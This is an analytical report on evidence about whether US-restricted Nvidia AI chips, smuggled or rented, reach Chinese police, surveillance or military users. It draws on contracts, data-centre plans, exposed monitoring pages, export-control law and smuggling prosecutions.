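No public record confirms that a Chinese police body, or a surveillance company on the Entity List, has received a smuggled A100, H100 or other chip above the performance limits. The buyers of restricted chips that C4ADS (2026) identified were universities and research institutes. Burgiss also found military buyers and warned that the chips could end up in "AI-driven surveillance", but didn't document a case.

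Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* quotes a March 2023 Financial Times report in which unnamed sources said that SenseTime had used intermediaries to buy banned US components. *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*, a summary of the same report, says that SenseTime bought hardware through subsidiaries that the US rules didn't cover. If so, some of the purchases may have been lawful. Neither account names the chips. SenseTime said it complied with international trade standards.

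The same report is more specific about iFlytek, a voice recognition company that the US also listed in 2019. Two employees said it rented access to A100s, which is good evidence that a listed company used powerful chips. But iFlytek could rent the chips without receiving any diverted hardware. According to Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services*, the employees said iFlytek used the chips to develop AI products, but did not say it ran a police system on them.

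Documentation is better for a less powerful chip, the Nvidia T4. IPVM, a US research group that covers the surveillance industry, obtained a December 2022 contract between Hikvision and Chengmai County, in Hainan province. The signed, 85-page contract is worth $6 million, according to Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance*. The Register's *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales* (2023) reports that the contract covers 210 cameras and software that sorts people into "unknown", "non-minority" and "Uyghur". The contract also apparently requires a server with at least eight T4s.

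The T4 is a data-centre card, but it has only about a fifteenth of an H100's total processing performance, so the limits on AI chips never covered it. These T4s could be diverted hardware because Hikvision is on the Entity List, but it is uncertain whether they were. Nvidia said that it had not sold to Hikvision since 2019 and that the cards might come from the second-hand market. Hikvision could also have bought them in the year or so between the T4's launch and its listing, and the rules allow some sales of weaker products made outside the US. It is also unclear from the contract alone whether the cards were delivered.

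Hikvision disputes both the source of the hardware and its use. It told The Register that its products have no minority recognition function and that it has not developed one since 2018. This statement is hard to reconcile with IPVM's description of the contract, unless the function came from older software or another supplier.

The T4 contract is one of several in which surveillance buyers specified Nvidia chips. IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* reports at least eight police projects that required Nvidia and Intel chips to run software for detecting Uyghurs. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* describes a system from Huawei and the facial recognition company Megvii that ran on Nvidia's P4, a predecessor of the T4.

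| Case | Hardware | Above the limits for AI chips? | Type of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Megvii system | P4 server cards | No | Company document | IPVM |
| Chengmai County, December 2022 | At least eight T4s | No | Signed contract | The Register |
| SenseTime, reported in March 2023 | "Banned components" | Not stated | Unnamed sources | Slashdot |
| iFlytek, reported in March 2023 | Rented A100s | Yes | Two unnamed employees | Slashdot |
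| Yanqi school, October 2024 | RTX 4060 Ti and RTX 3050 cards | No | Contract | Kondi |
| Minzu University, 2025 or early 2026 | "Facial recognition server" | Not stated | Awarded contract | C4ADS |

The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that police don't use diverted chips. IPVM says China has sharply restricted access to documents like the Chengmai contract, and police have good reason to keep their purchases quiet. But the PLA is secretive too, and its units have still named restricted chips in hundreds of public records. If police bureaus were buying A100s and H100s in similar numbers, researchers would probably have found some of their purchase notices.

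Military and police uses are also hard to separate. The Cyberspace Force carries out domestic surveillance too, so the A100s that one of its units sought for password cracking could be used for that as easily as for foreign espionage.

China's own rules may also discourage police from buying the most powerful legal imports. China bars government agencies and the military from buying the H200 because of security concerns, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). A police bureau that obeyed this rule would have to use Chinese chips or older Nvidia hardware, or pay a company to do the computing. But public universities have bought H200s, so the rule is not a reliable guide to what public bodies buy.

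### Whether surveillance will need restricted chips

Kondi's findings suggest that the limits on AI chips largely don't cover the hardware used for surveillance, and the evidence on facial recognition supports this well. The terminals at Yanqi, the T4s in Hainan and the hard drives in Xinjiang all work without a chip as powerful as an A100. To affect a school like Yanqi, the performance limits would have to be low enough to cover ordinary gaming cards, which would also affect millions of people who have nothing to do with surveillance.

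Others expect chips to matter more as surveillance changes. Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) argues that export controls on advanced GPUs created a well-documented bottleneck for China from late 2023 and disrupted its training of large AI systems. The bottleneck would affect surveillance mainly through the companies that develop surveillance software. Watrix, for example, used Nvidia chips to train its gait recognition software, even if its customers could run it on much weaker hardware.

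Newer systems may also need more computing in daily use. A conventional system looks for known faces, but a video search system lets an officer type a description such as "man in a red jacket carrying a ladder". This requires a larger model to convert much of the recorded video into vectors, not only the faces. A language model that processes police files, phone messages and social media posts does far more arithmetic for each record than a face matcher does for each face. Data-centre chips would be an obvious choice for a city with tens of thousands of cameras.

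Police can run surveillance systems without restricted chips by analysing footage from only the most important cameras, accepting slower results or using Chinese processors. MLex's *China's SenseTime diversifies chip mix for AI capabilities amid US controls* reports that SenseTime is moving towards Chinese chips because of stricter US rules. Trials of DeepSeek by Chinese police are consistent with growing demand for computing, but they don't show a need for restricted chips.

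Existing contracts therefore support the argument that export controls miss surveillance hardware. The argument that restricted chips matter for surveillance is a reasonable forecast about future systems. A police contract for video search that specified H100s or H20s would be much stronger evidence for it, particularly if the buyer had first tested Chinese chips and found them inadequate.

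## Shared data centres and rented computing

A police bureau or military unit can rent time on chips in a commercial data centre instead of buying them, so no chips arrive at its own premises. An investigator who finds restricted chips in the data centre may learn who operates them, but their use depends on the customers, who can change from hour to hour.

### What the operator of a data centre can see

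Suppose a data centre has a server with eight H100s that runs an online shop's chatbot during the day. At midnight, when few people are shopping, the operator's scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines) moves the chatbot onto two of the chips and gives the other six to another customer. That customer might be a police bureau searching the day's video, or a naval institute simulating sonar echoes. By morning the chatbot has all eight chips back. The server hasn't moved, and its serial numbers and import papers are the same as if the shop had used it all night.

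Customers can share a single chip, because Nvidia lets operators divide an H100 into as many as seven separate parts. Other customers rent whole servers for months, as Northwestern Polytechnical University's cybersecurity school did with H200s. The use is easier to establish in these cases because the hardware stays with one user for a while.

A full set of an operator's logs would often identify the customer who used particular chips, but only sometimes the work they were used for. Operators usually bill by the hour, so they need to log which account used which chips and for how long. The account leads to a contract, and the contract to a company or public body. That customer may be a reseller that rents a block of servers and sublets them in smaller portions, in which case the operator may know only the reseller's name. The logs don't normally describe the task, and a customer can give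 a model a meaningless file name, encrypt the data and delete everything afterwards. Outsiders rarely see the logs unless a court or an auditor demands them.

### Plans for 115,000 chips in Xinjiang and Qinghai

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in the deserts of Xinjiang and the neighbouring province of Qinghai. Its reporters had read investment approvals, tenders and company filings. According to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, local governments approved 39 data centre projects there in the last quarter of 2024 alone. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that a single state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, would hold about 70% of the chips, or 80,500. Together, the projects would need more than 14,000 servers.

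Most of these documents are weaker evidence than an award notice. They show what the developers hoped to install and that they were willing to name restricted chips to officials, but not how they would get the chips. The developers also had a reason to exaggerate. Local authorities offered cheap or free electricity and operating subsidies, so a more impressive plan may have attracted more support.

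People familiar with the US government's smuggling investigations told Bloomberg they hadn't heard of the projects and doubted that any network could bring more than 100,000 restricted chips into China, let alone into one region. Two senior Biden administration officials thought there were about 25,000 such chips in the whole country.

That estimate now looks much too low. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025 is more than ten times as high, and the desert projects would have needed 7% to 40% of all the smuggled chips. China as a whole could plausibly have obtained 115,000 chips, but it would be surprising if that many had gone to one remote region.

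Nvidia objected on technical grounds, telling Bloomberg that building data centres from unofficial or used parts is risky and impractical, and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. These problems are a serious obstacle to training a large model, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. They matter less to a company that rents out servers one at a time, because a fault in one server affects only one customer.

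By June 2025 at least seven of the projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services, and a large solar power tower stood at Yiwu. Nobody appears to have published a newer count or shown that the planned chips arrived. The Chinese government has said that a data centre in Xinjiang already provides 24,000 petaflops (a measure of calculating speed) to cities such as Chongqing. Tom's Hardware equates this to about 12,000 H100s, but enough Huawei chips could reach the same speed, so the figure doesn't show which chips the centre uses.

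Either chip could also be in Yiwu lawfully by now, because the eased licensing policy of January 2026 covers both.

Under one of the plans, Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, would install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s in several phases. The Decoder's *Bloomberg: China's AI expansion in Xinjiang* reports that Nyocor intended to lease the first 250 servers to Infinigence AI, a company that wants to make computing power as widely available as electricity. If Infinigence rented the servers out in turn, Nyocor might not know who was using its chips, and a tax inspector or journalist visiting the building would know even less.

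The location of data centres in Xinjiang is poor evidence that they are used in the surveillance of Uyghurs, because developers have other reasons to build there. The region has cheap land, plenty of wind, sun and coal, and a climate that helps to cool the machines. Kondi describes a national programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which Beijing launched in 2022 to build data centres in the west that serve eastern cities. Xinjiang isn't one of the programme's eight official hubs, but developers there have followed its example.

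Kondi argues that these remote sites suit training algorithms, including those for predictive policing, because training doesn't require the quick responses that many commercial services do, though the same is true of training a translation model. Kondi's stronger point is that, as of 2025, the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, the paramilitary organisation that runs the Yanqi school, owned and operated several data centres in the region. It is not clear whether any of them contain restricted chips.

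### The B300s on China Telecom's network

Better evidence of restricted chips in operation comes from October 2026. *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* (Liu) reports that Lava, an Israeli security company, detected 32 of Nvidia's B300s on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned phone and internet company, by reading data from monitoring software. In July, Lava had reported a similar search that found 36,872 server management controllers exposed to the internet, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces*. These small processors let an administrator restart or reinstall a server remotely.

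The monitoring system was Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, and anyone could read its data without a password, according to *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. Data centre operators use this program to check on their chips. It collects readings from each chip, typically the model name, an identification number, the temperature, the power consumption and how busy the chip is, and puts them on a plain text page for other software to read. Operators should keep the page inside their own network, because if it is open to the internet, anyone who finds the address can read it.

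A chip has to be installed and switched on to produce these readings, so Lava's finding reaches the fourth stage of evidence, a running machine, which the military tenders don't. Someone could fake such a page, as security researchers do when they set up decoys for hackers, but there is no sign of that here. Thirty-two chips would fill four ordinary servers.

The finding is weaker evidence of who has the chips and where they are. Lava couldn't determine their physical location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. China Telecom sells internet connections and space in its data centres, so machines on its network may belong to its customers. Kondi notes that the company also has active branches in Europe and Australia, and that its website still lists data centres in the United States.

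The servers are most likely in mainland China. If so, they are almost certainly diverted hardware, because the B300 is too powerful to qualify under the eased H200 policy. The same chips might be legal in a data centre abroad.

Nvidia responded that chip smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", which addresses the scale of smuggling but doesn't explain how these B300s got onto the network. Thirty-two chips are very few, but this kind of search finds only machines left unprotected by mistake, so it can't show how many others there are.

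The same kind of page can sometimes give a clue about how the chips are used. If an operator manages its servers with Kubernetes, a common program for sharing machines between jobs, DCGM Exporter can add the name of the job to each chip's readings. A job called "traffic-camera-search" would suggest surveillance, though an operator can call a job anything. Lava reported the model and number of the chips but not the jobs they were running.

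A month later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a very large data centre in Shanghai, according to Raw Story's *Nvidia's most powerful banned chips turn up at Chinese site* (2026). Bloomberg also traced one rack of GB300s to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*, 2026). Tracing a rack to its manufacturer can help show how it reached China, but an investigator would still need the data centre's customer records to find out who uses it.

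### China Telecom's customers in Xinjiang

China Telecom's subsidiary in Xinjiang has customers with much closer ties to the security services. Kondi found that in March 2026 it had at least four data centres in the region, in Urumqi, Aksu, Hami and Korla. Kondi also found that it held several contracts with the Corps, which the US, the UK, Canada, the EU and Australia have sanctioned.

Under a four-year contract, the company will build and maintain a dedicated facility for a statistics bureau's servers, storage and networking equipment. Another contract covers a year of services for the equipment room of the Corps' education bureau and its units, including vocational schools. The most expensive, at about 7.6 million yuan ($1.1 million), is for a medical insurance platform and includes new server racks and data links.

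These are civilian offices, although they belong to an organisation that also does policing. Kondi is concerned that the authorities are combining education, medical and other records, which could make it easier to monitor people. The contracts describe ordinary hosting and maintenance.

China Telecom Xinjiang also serves more than 21 other organisations, including a highway authority and a customs logistics centre. One customer appears only as "A Unit", a label that Chinese authorities generally use for military or intelligence agencies. Kondi doesn't say what the company provides to this unit. It could be anything from phone lines to servers. Kondi treats relationships of this kind as signs of risk, but acknowledges that they are "not strictly data center contracts".

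Kondi adds that China Telecom Xinjiang buys services from defence contractors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one of the three contractors named, China Telecom Digital Intelligence Technology, appears from its name to belong to the same corporate group.

Together, the two findings suggest that China Telecom has B300s and works for the Corps and the military, but nothing published connects the chips to those customers. Lava didn't place the B300s in Xinjiang or with the Xinjiang subsidiary. The statistics bureau is paying to house its own servers, so its work would run on those and not on chips that China Telecom rents out. All the technology that Kondi identified in the region's data centre documents was below the limits for AI chips.

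To close this gap, an investigator would need the address of the building that houses the B300s, the name of the account that uses them and that customer's contract to pay for GPU time. An invoice from China Telecom Xinjiang to the Corps for B300 hours would provide most of this. The investigator still wouldn't know what the GPUs were used for unless the invoice or the job logs included a description of the task.

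US sanctions on China Telecom do little to stop it from buying hardware. In 2021 the US barred Americans from trading its shares and barred the company from federal contracts, but it is not on the Entity List. Kondi recommends adding the company and its provincial subsidiaries. Listing them would make little difference to B300s, which already need a licence for China, but it would cover the less powerful equipment that makes up most of what Kondi found.

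### Computing that the PLA rents

The PLA itself rents computing. The best example is the Joint Logistics Support Force's contract with Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells time on commercial computers. WireScreen describes the contract as a framework for GPU "machine-hours" worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million). The chips stay in a commercial data centre in China and the military sends its jobs there over a network, so, as WireScreen points out, there is no shipment to stop at the border.

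Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school paid about 11 yuan per chip-hour for its rented H200s. At that rate, 20 million yuan would buy around 1.85 million chip-hours, equivalent to about 210 H200s running day and night for a year, or about two-thirds of the chip-hours that DeepSeek used to train V3. The true amount of computing could be quite different, because WireScreen's announcement doesn't specify which chips Paratera offers, and a "machine" may mean a whole server. A framework also often sets a maximum, so the buyer may spend much less.

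The contract is good evidence that a military body arranged to use rented chips, but not of what it used them for. The Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles supplies, transport and military hospitals, might use the computing time to plan deliveries or analyse medical scans, or it might have bought the time for other units. It is also uncertain whether the hardware was diverted, since Paratera may have bought its chips before the export controls or may offer Chinese ones.

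Most of the PLA requests for American computing that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for chips to install on the unit's own premises, but several were for access to chips owned by others. They describe only one of these in detail, the July 2024 request for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer. That equals about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, or roughly 18 servers with 64 cores each. Core-hours normally measure work on ordinary processors, so most of the request was probably for conventional simulation.

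The supplier also had to be able to provide V100s or A100s, but the published description doesn't specify how many the unit wanted or for how long. McFaul and Bresnick call this a request for "controlled U.S. hardware", although V100s alone would have met the requirement.

To use rented computing for classified work, a military unit would have to send its data to a commercial company or persuade the company to set aside an isolated part of its data centre. Military units are therefore most likely to rent machines for unclassified work, such as general research or preparing a model that they then run on their own computers. Renting is also useful to a unit that needs a lot of computing for only a few weeks.

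### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies can also rent computing in other countries, where data centres may lawfully own chips that the US doesn't allow into China. 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* relays a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health care. The company rented 32 racks of GB200s, about 2,300 chips, from an Indonesian company. INF Tech wasn't on the Entity List, and the arrangement was legal at the time. The chips weren't diverted, because they were where the export rules allowed them to be.

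This was possible because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law in this area, covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. A customer in Shanghai who sends a job to a chip in Indonesia does not export, re-export or transfer the chip. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the international law firm Freshfields, explains that the rules therefore didn't generally stop data centres from selling remote access. The rules could still apply if the customer also gained access to controlled technology, for example, and Americans who helped with certain activities might need a licence of their own.

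According to Morrison Foerster, the BIS rule of November 2026 controls the end use of the chips, so the licence covers the hardware in the data centre and not the customer's access to it. BIS may have chosen this approach because its power to regulate the rental itself is in doubt. Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Washington research institute IAPS, says more cautiously that the controls don't clearly reach rented computing.

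An arrangement like INF Tech's would now be about four times the rule's threshold for "significant" computing. Each Blackwell chip has a total processing performance of more than 21,000, so 2,300 of them come to over 48 million. Exporters now also need a licence for most shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia.

A smaller rental, such as the 210 H200s that the Paratera framework might pay for, would be well below the threshold. The older rules on military end use could still apply to a military customer, but only if the exporter knew about that customer. But a PLA institute could rent through a civilian reseller, and it may be unclear who owns the data centre, as C4ADS found with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware.

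Congress has considered giving BIS clear authority over the rental itself. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Caixin, *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips*, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled chip over a network, but BIS would still have to decide which chips, countries and customers to cover. Cloud companies would have to adjust considerably, because they have worked for almost twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

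The Senate had not voted on its version of the Remote Access Security Act by the end of July, and IAPS considers that version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. Freshfields thought the bill might pass as part of the annual defence bill. In early December the House added three bills on chip exports to its defence bill, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them.

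According to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026), the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in American data centres under both Biden and Trump. This is another gap in export controls, which are difficult to apply when the chips never leave the country.

Nvidia has introduced its own limits. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's partners abroad now face a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. Such a quota would still allow a large amount of work for Chinese customers, and it depends on customers' nationality, not on how they use the chips.

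Neither of the two PLA rentals described above is known to involve a data centre abroad. A military unit would have good reason to avoid one because a foreign operator could inspect its account, give its records to US investigators or cut off its access. Foreign rentals probably matter more to the PLA indirectly, when a Chinese company trains a model abroad and publishes it for anyone to use.

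## Prosecutions, trade data and recovered parts

Unlike rented computing, a smuggled server crosses borders, leaving behind invoices, customs declarations and bank transfers. US prosecutors and trade researchers follow these records from the seller towards China. They often learn who first bought the servers, which countries they passed through and roughly what they cost, but usually lose track of the servers at a trading company or freight firm. Ukrainian specialists who take apart a crashed Russian drone already know what its computer was for, but have to work backwards to find out who sold it.

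### What prosecutors have to prove

Prosecutors can win an export case without identifying the end user. Exporting the most advanced AI chips to China or Hong Kong requires a licence regardless of who receives them, so prosecutors mainly have to show that the defendants knowingly sent chips there without one, or conspired to. American investigators also can't easily check which Chinese organisation installed the servers.

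Most Justice Department announcements cite military use as a reason for the export controls, without alleging that the chips in the case were used that way. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal, to send 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors added that China wants AI for its armed forces, for designing weapons of mass destruction and for surveillance. This claim describes national policy and is not evidence of how these 400 chips were used.

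Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation in Houston, came slightly closer to identifying a buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s that a Texas businessman and others exported or tried to export. Two other defendants allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and of "a China-based AI technology company". The department didn't name the AI company, which may have wanted the chips for its own models or for resale. Its only comment on military use was that such chips have both civilian and military applications.

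Some cases involve no delivery. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a $170 million order for 750 servers, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The sale fell through, as did a later order for 500 more. In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia says the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us". Like a failed military tender, the case is evidence of demand, but no Chinese user can have used those servers.

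### Charges that mention the government or the military

On 1 October 2026, the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade, a computer company near Los Angeles. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI assistant director, said that Lui had allegedly "sold the Chinese government" American technology worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

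This claim about a buyer is unusually direct, but Rozhavsky named no agency, and "the Chinese government" could mean a ministry, a public university, the police or the army. The payments described so far don't identify an agency either. Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers, with about 8,500 chips if each server held eight. A government purchase of that size could supply many offices.

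In the other case, the largest of all, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two other men in March 2026 over servers sent to China, describing the buyers only as customers there (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). On 8 December they unsealed a superseding (replacement) indictment that added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao. Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in charge, said the servers went to customers "including those with ties to the Chinese military" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

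McDonald's statement links diverted servers to military-linked customers more plainly than any earlier statement in these cases. But McDonald did not name the customers, and "ties" is a broad word. It could describe a missile laboratory or Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of alleged military companies and for which Washington has approved chips.

The most specific military detail concerns Shao. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an AFP story, reports that Shao owns several companies, one of which develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the Justice Department. That company could use GPUs, for example to simulate radar echoes, but the reported allegation covers what it makes, not which computers it runs. Prosecutors describe Shao as someone who used front companies to finance and forward other people's orders.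 If a trial showed that the radar company kept some of the servers, the case would have a military end user.

The table also includes an earlier California case, which Bloomberg Law reported in *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025). The details of guilty pleas in the Super Micro case come from EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

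| Case | Value and chips | Route | Status | End user or military use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Monte, August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars, including H100s | California to China | Two arrested | None reported | Bloomberg Law |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | 400 A100s sent; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | Four charged | No user named; military use only a general risk | U.S. Department of Justice |
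| Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged | Unnamed AI company involved; military use only a general risk | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Thai orders, March 2026 | $170 million for 750 servers, 600 with a controlled chip | Thailand | Three charged; sale never completed | No user named; military use only a general risk | U.S. Department of Justice |
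| Super Micro, March and December 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million diverted in a few weeks | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one awaiting trial, two fugitives | Customers with military ties alleged, none named by McDonald | U.S. Department of Justice; EconoTimes |
| EarthMade, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | One arrested | "Chinese government" alleged, no agency named | U.S. Department of Justice; Kovar |

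The values aren't comparable, because some include chips that never left the US. Epoch AI, for example, counts only 1,776 chips from Operation Gatekeeper, the number that apparently reached China, according to the plea deal. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $160 million would have bought about three times as many.

A guilty plea is much better evidence that restricted chips entered China than a tender is, but it may not name anyone who wanted them, whereas a tender does. No published record appears to trace a server from an indictment to a named military unit.

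### Addresses, payments and testimony

Prosecutors probably know more about the buyers than they have announced. In the March indictment, they allege that the Super Micro defendants used encrypted messages to discuss where in China the servers should go. Delivery addresses could lead to a data centre, an institute or just a reseller's warehouse.

Testimony could also help show who ran the servers. EconoTimes reports that Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty in November 2026 and agreed to give evidence if prosecutors want it. Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. But a broker may know only the next company in the chain, and prosecutors can win without showing the jury who the final user was.

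The payments are another lead. The Houston defendants received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, and the Florida defendants received $3.89 million. A payer may be the end user or a dealer reselling the servers. The payer's customer and bank records would show which, but they are in China.

In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300s had entered China, according to EconoTimes. If each server held eight chips, that is 592 B300s. Lava later detected 32 B300s on China Telecom's network. An investigator with those chips' identification numbers and the manufacturer's records could check whether any came from the servers in the Taiwanese case, but nobody has reported a match.

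Journalists have occasionally learned more about a buyer than court cases have revealed. Epoch AI cites a press interview with a broker, known as William, who arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips for a Chinese appliance manufacturer. The company might want them for product design or a voice assistant. This is only one order, but it is far larger than any of the university purchases, and the buyer looks entirely commercial.

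### Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia

Trade researchers can find shipments over which prosecutors have not charged anyone. C4ADS identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each. That average is close to what Lui allegedly paid for one server, so a typical shipment may have contained a single server.

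A customs record usually lists the sender, the receiver, the goods and their value. This makes it better evidence of movement than a tender or a contract, but it is poor evidence of use, because the receiver may be a trading company that passes the server on within a week. Restricted chips also need a US licence to go to Hong Kong, so a shipment there may already be illegal, but its final holder could be in Hong Kong, Shenzhen or another country. C4ADS writes only that chips on these routes "likely" reach Chinese end users.

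The 50 shipments are also probably an unrepresentative sample. Researchers can find a shipment only if its goods were described accurately enough to recognise, and smugglers often don't do that. In the Houston case, the paperwork allegedly listed the GPUs as generic computer parts. A search for Nvidia model names would miss such shipments and find those of exporters who were careless or believed they were acting lawfully. The $13.4 million is about half of one per cent of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

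Chips can also become hard to trace through records before they leave American ownership. In November 2026 CBS News found that some US-based companies owned by Chinese investors had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). This matters for end use mainly because it adds another step, and when chips are leased, the purchase record may never name the company that runs them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar point to a Senate committee in December, saying that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026).

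### Megaspeed

The largest unexplained gap in the trade data involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and whose ownership C4ADS examined. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia inspected the company's sites, it counted servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, enough to fill more than 6,000 eight-chip servers.

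Chips that were imported but don't appear in an inventory may have been smuggled, but they may also be in storage, in transit or in a building the inspectors didn't visit. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it found. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports two reasons to doubt Nvidia's account. Nvidia's count of the chips its partners had sold to Megaspeed was also 50,000 too low, possibly the same 50,000 missing from the inventory. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited also said they had no Megaspeed hardware. However, Bloomberg's first investigation found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, according to Thairath Online.

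Some evidence suggests that Megaspeed has links to China. In October 2025 Senator Cotton's office (2025) cited press findings that Megaspeed had bought chips through a subsidiary of Inspur, a sanctioned Chinese server company, and that its executives mostly lived in China. US officials had also found restricted chips at a Malaysian data centre, still in their boxes and not in use. C4ADS concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders.

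In the December indictment, prosecutors now allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and arranged their shipment to China. Oreskovic writes that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The indictment charges Shao and two men connected to Super Micro, but not Megaspeed.

Megaspeed replied the next day that Shao had never worked for it and had no authority to act in its name, according to Kommersant's *Megaspeed ответила на обвинения США по делу о поставках серверов Nvidia* (2026). It said it was investigating internally, would cooperate with the US and might sue Shao. It had earlier said that six months of inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations" (China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026)).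 In November it hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)).

The inspections do less to rebut the new charges than the old suspicions. If Shao ordered servers through front companies, as prosecutors allege, they would not have appeared in Megaspeed's inventory, and an honest count at its data centres would have missed them. The census will have the same limitation unless the law firm also examines payments and orders made by others.

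Nvidia's account also warrants some caution, because Megaspeed was a large customer and Nvidia's board is investigating Huang's personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 and has since sent only parts and replacements, with the Commerce Department's permission. Stanciuc reports that, according to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. These may have come from another supplier. They were worth nearly 60 times as much as the 50 shipments C4ADS traced combined.

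US officials also believe that the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, and The New York Times has reported that several Megaspeed executives were in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. China denies the espionage claims. Even if they are true, they don't show what the chips were used for, since a spy agency might have been more interested in Nvidia's plans than in renting its hardware.

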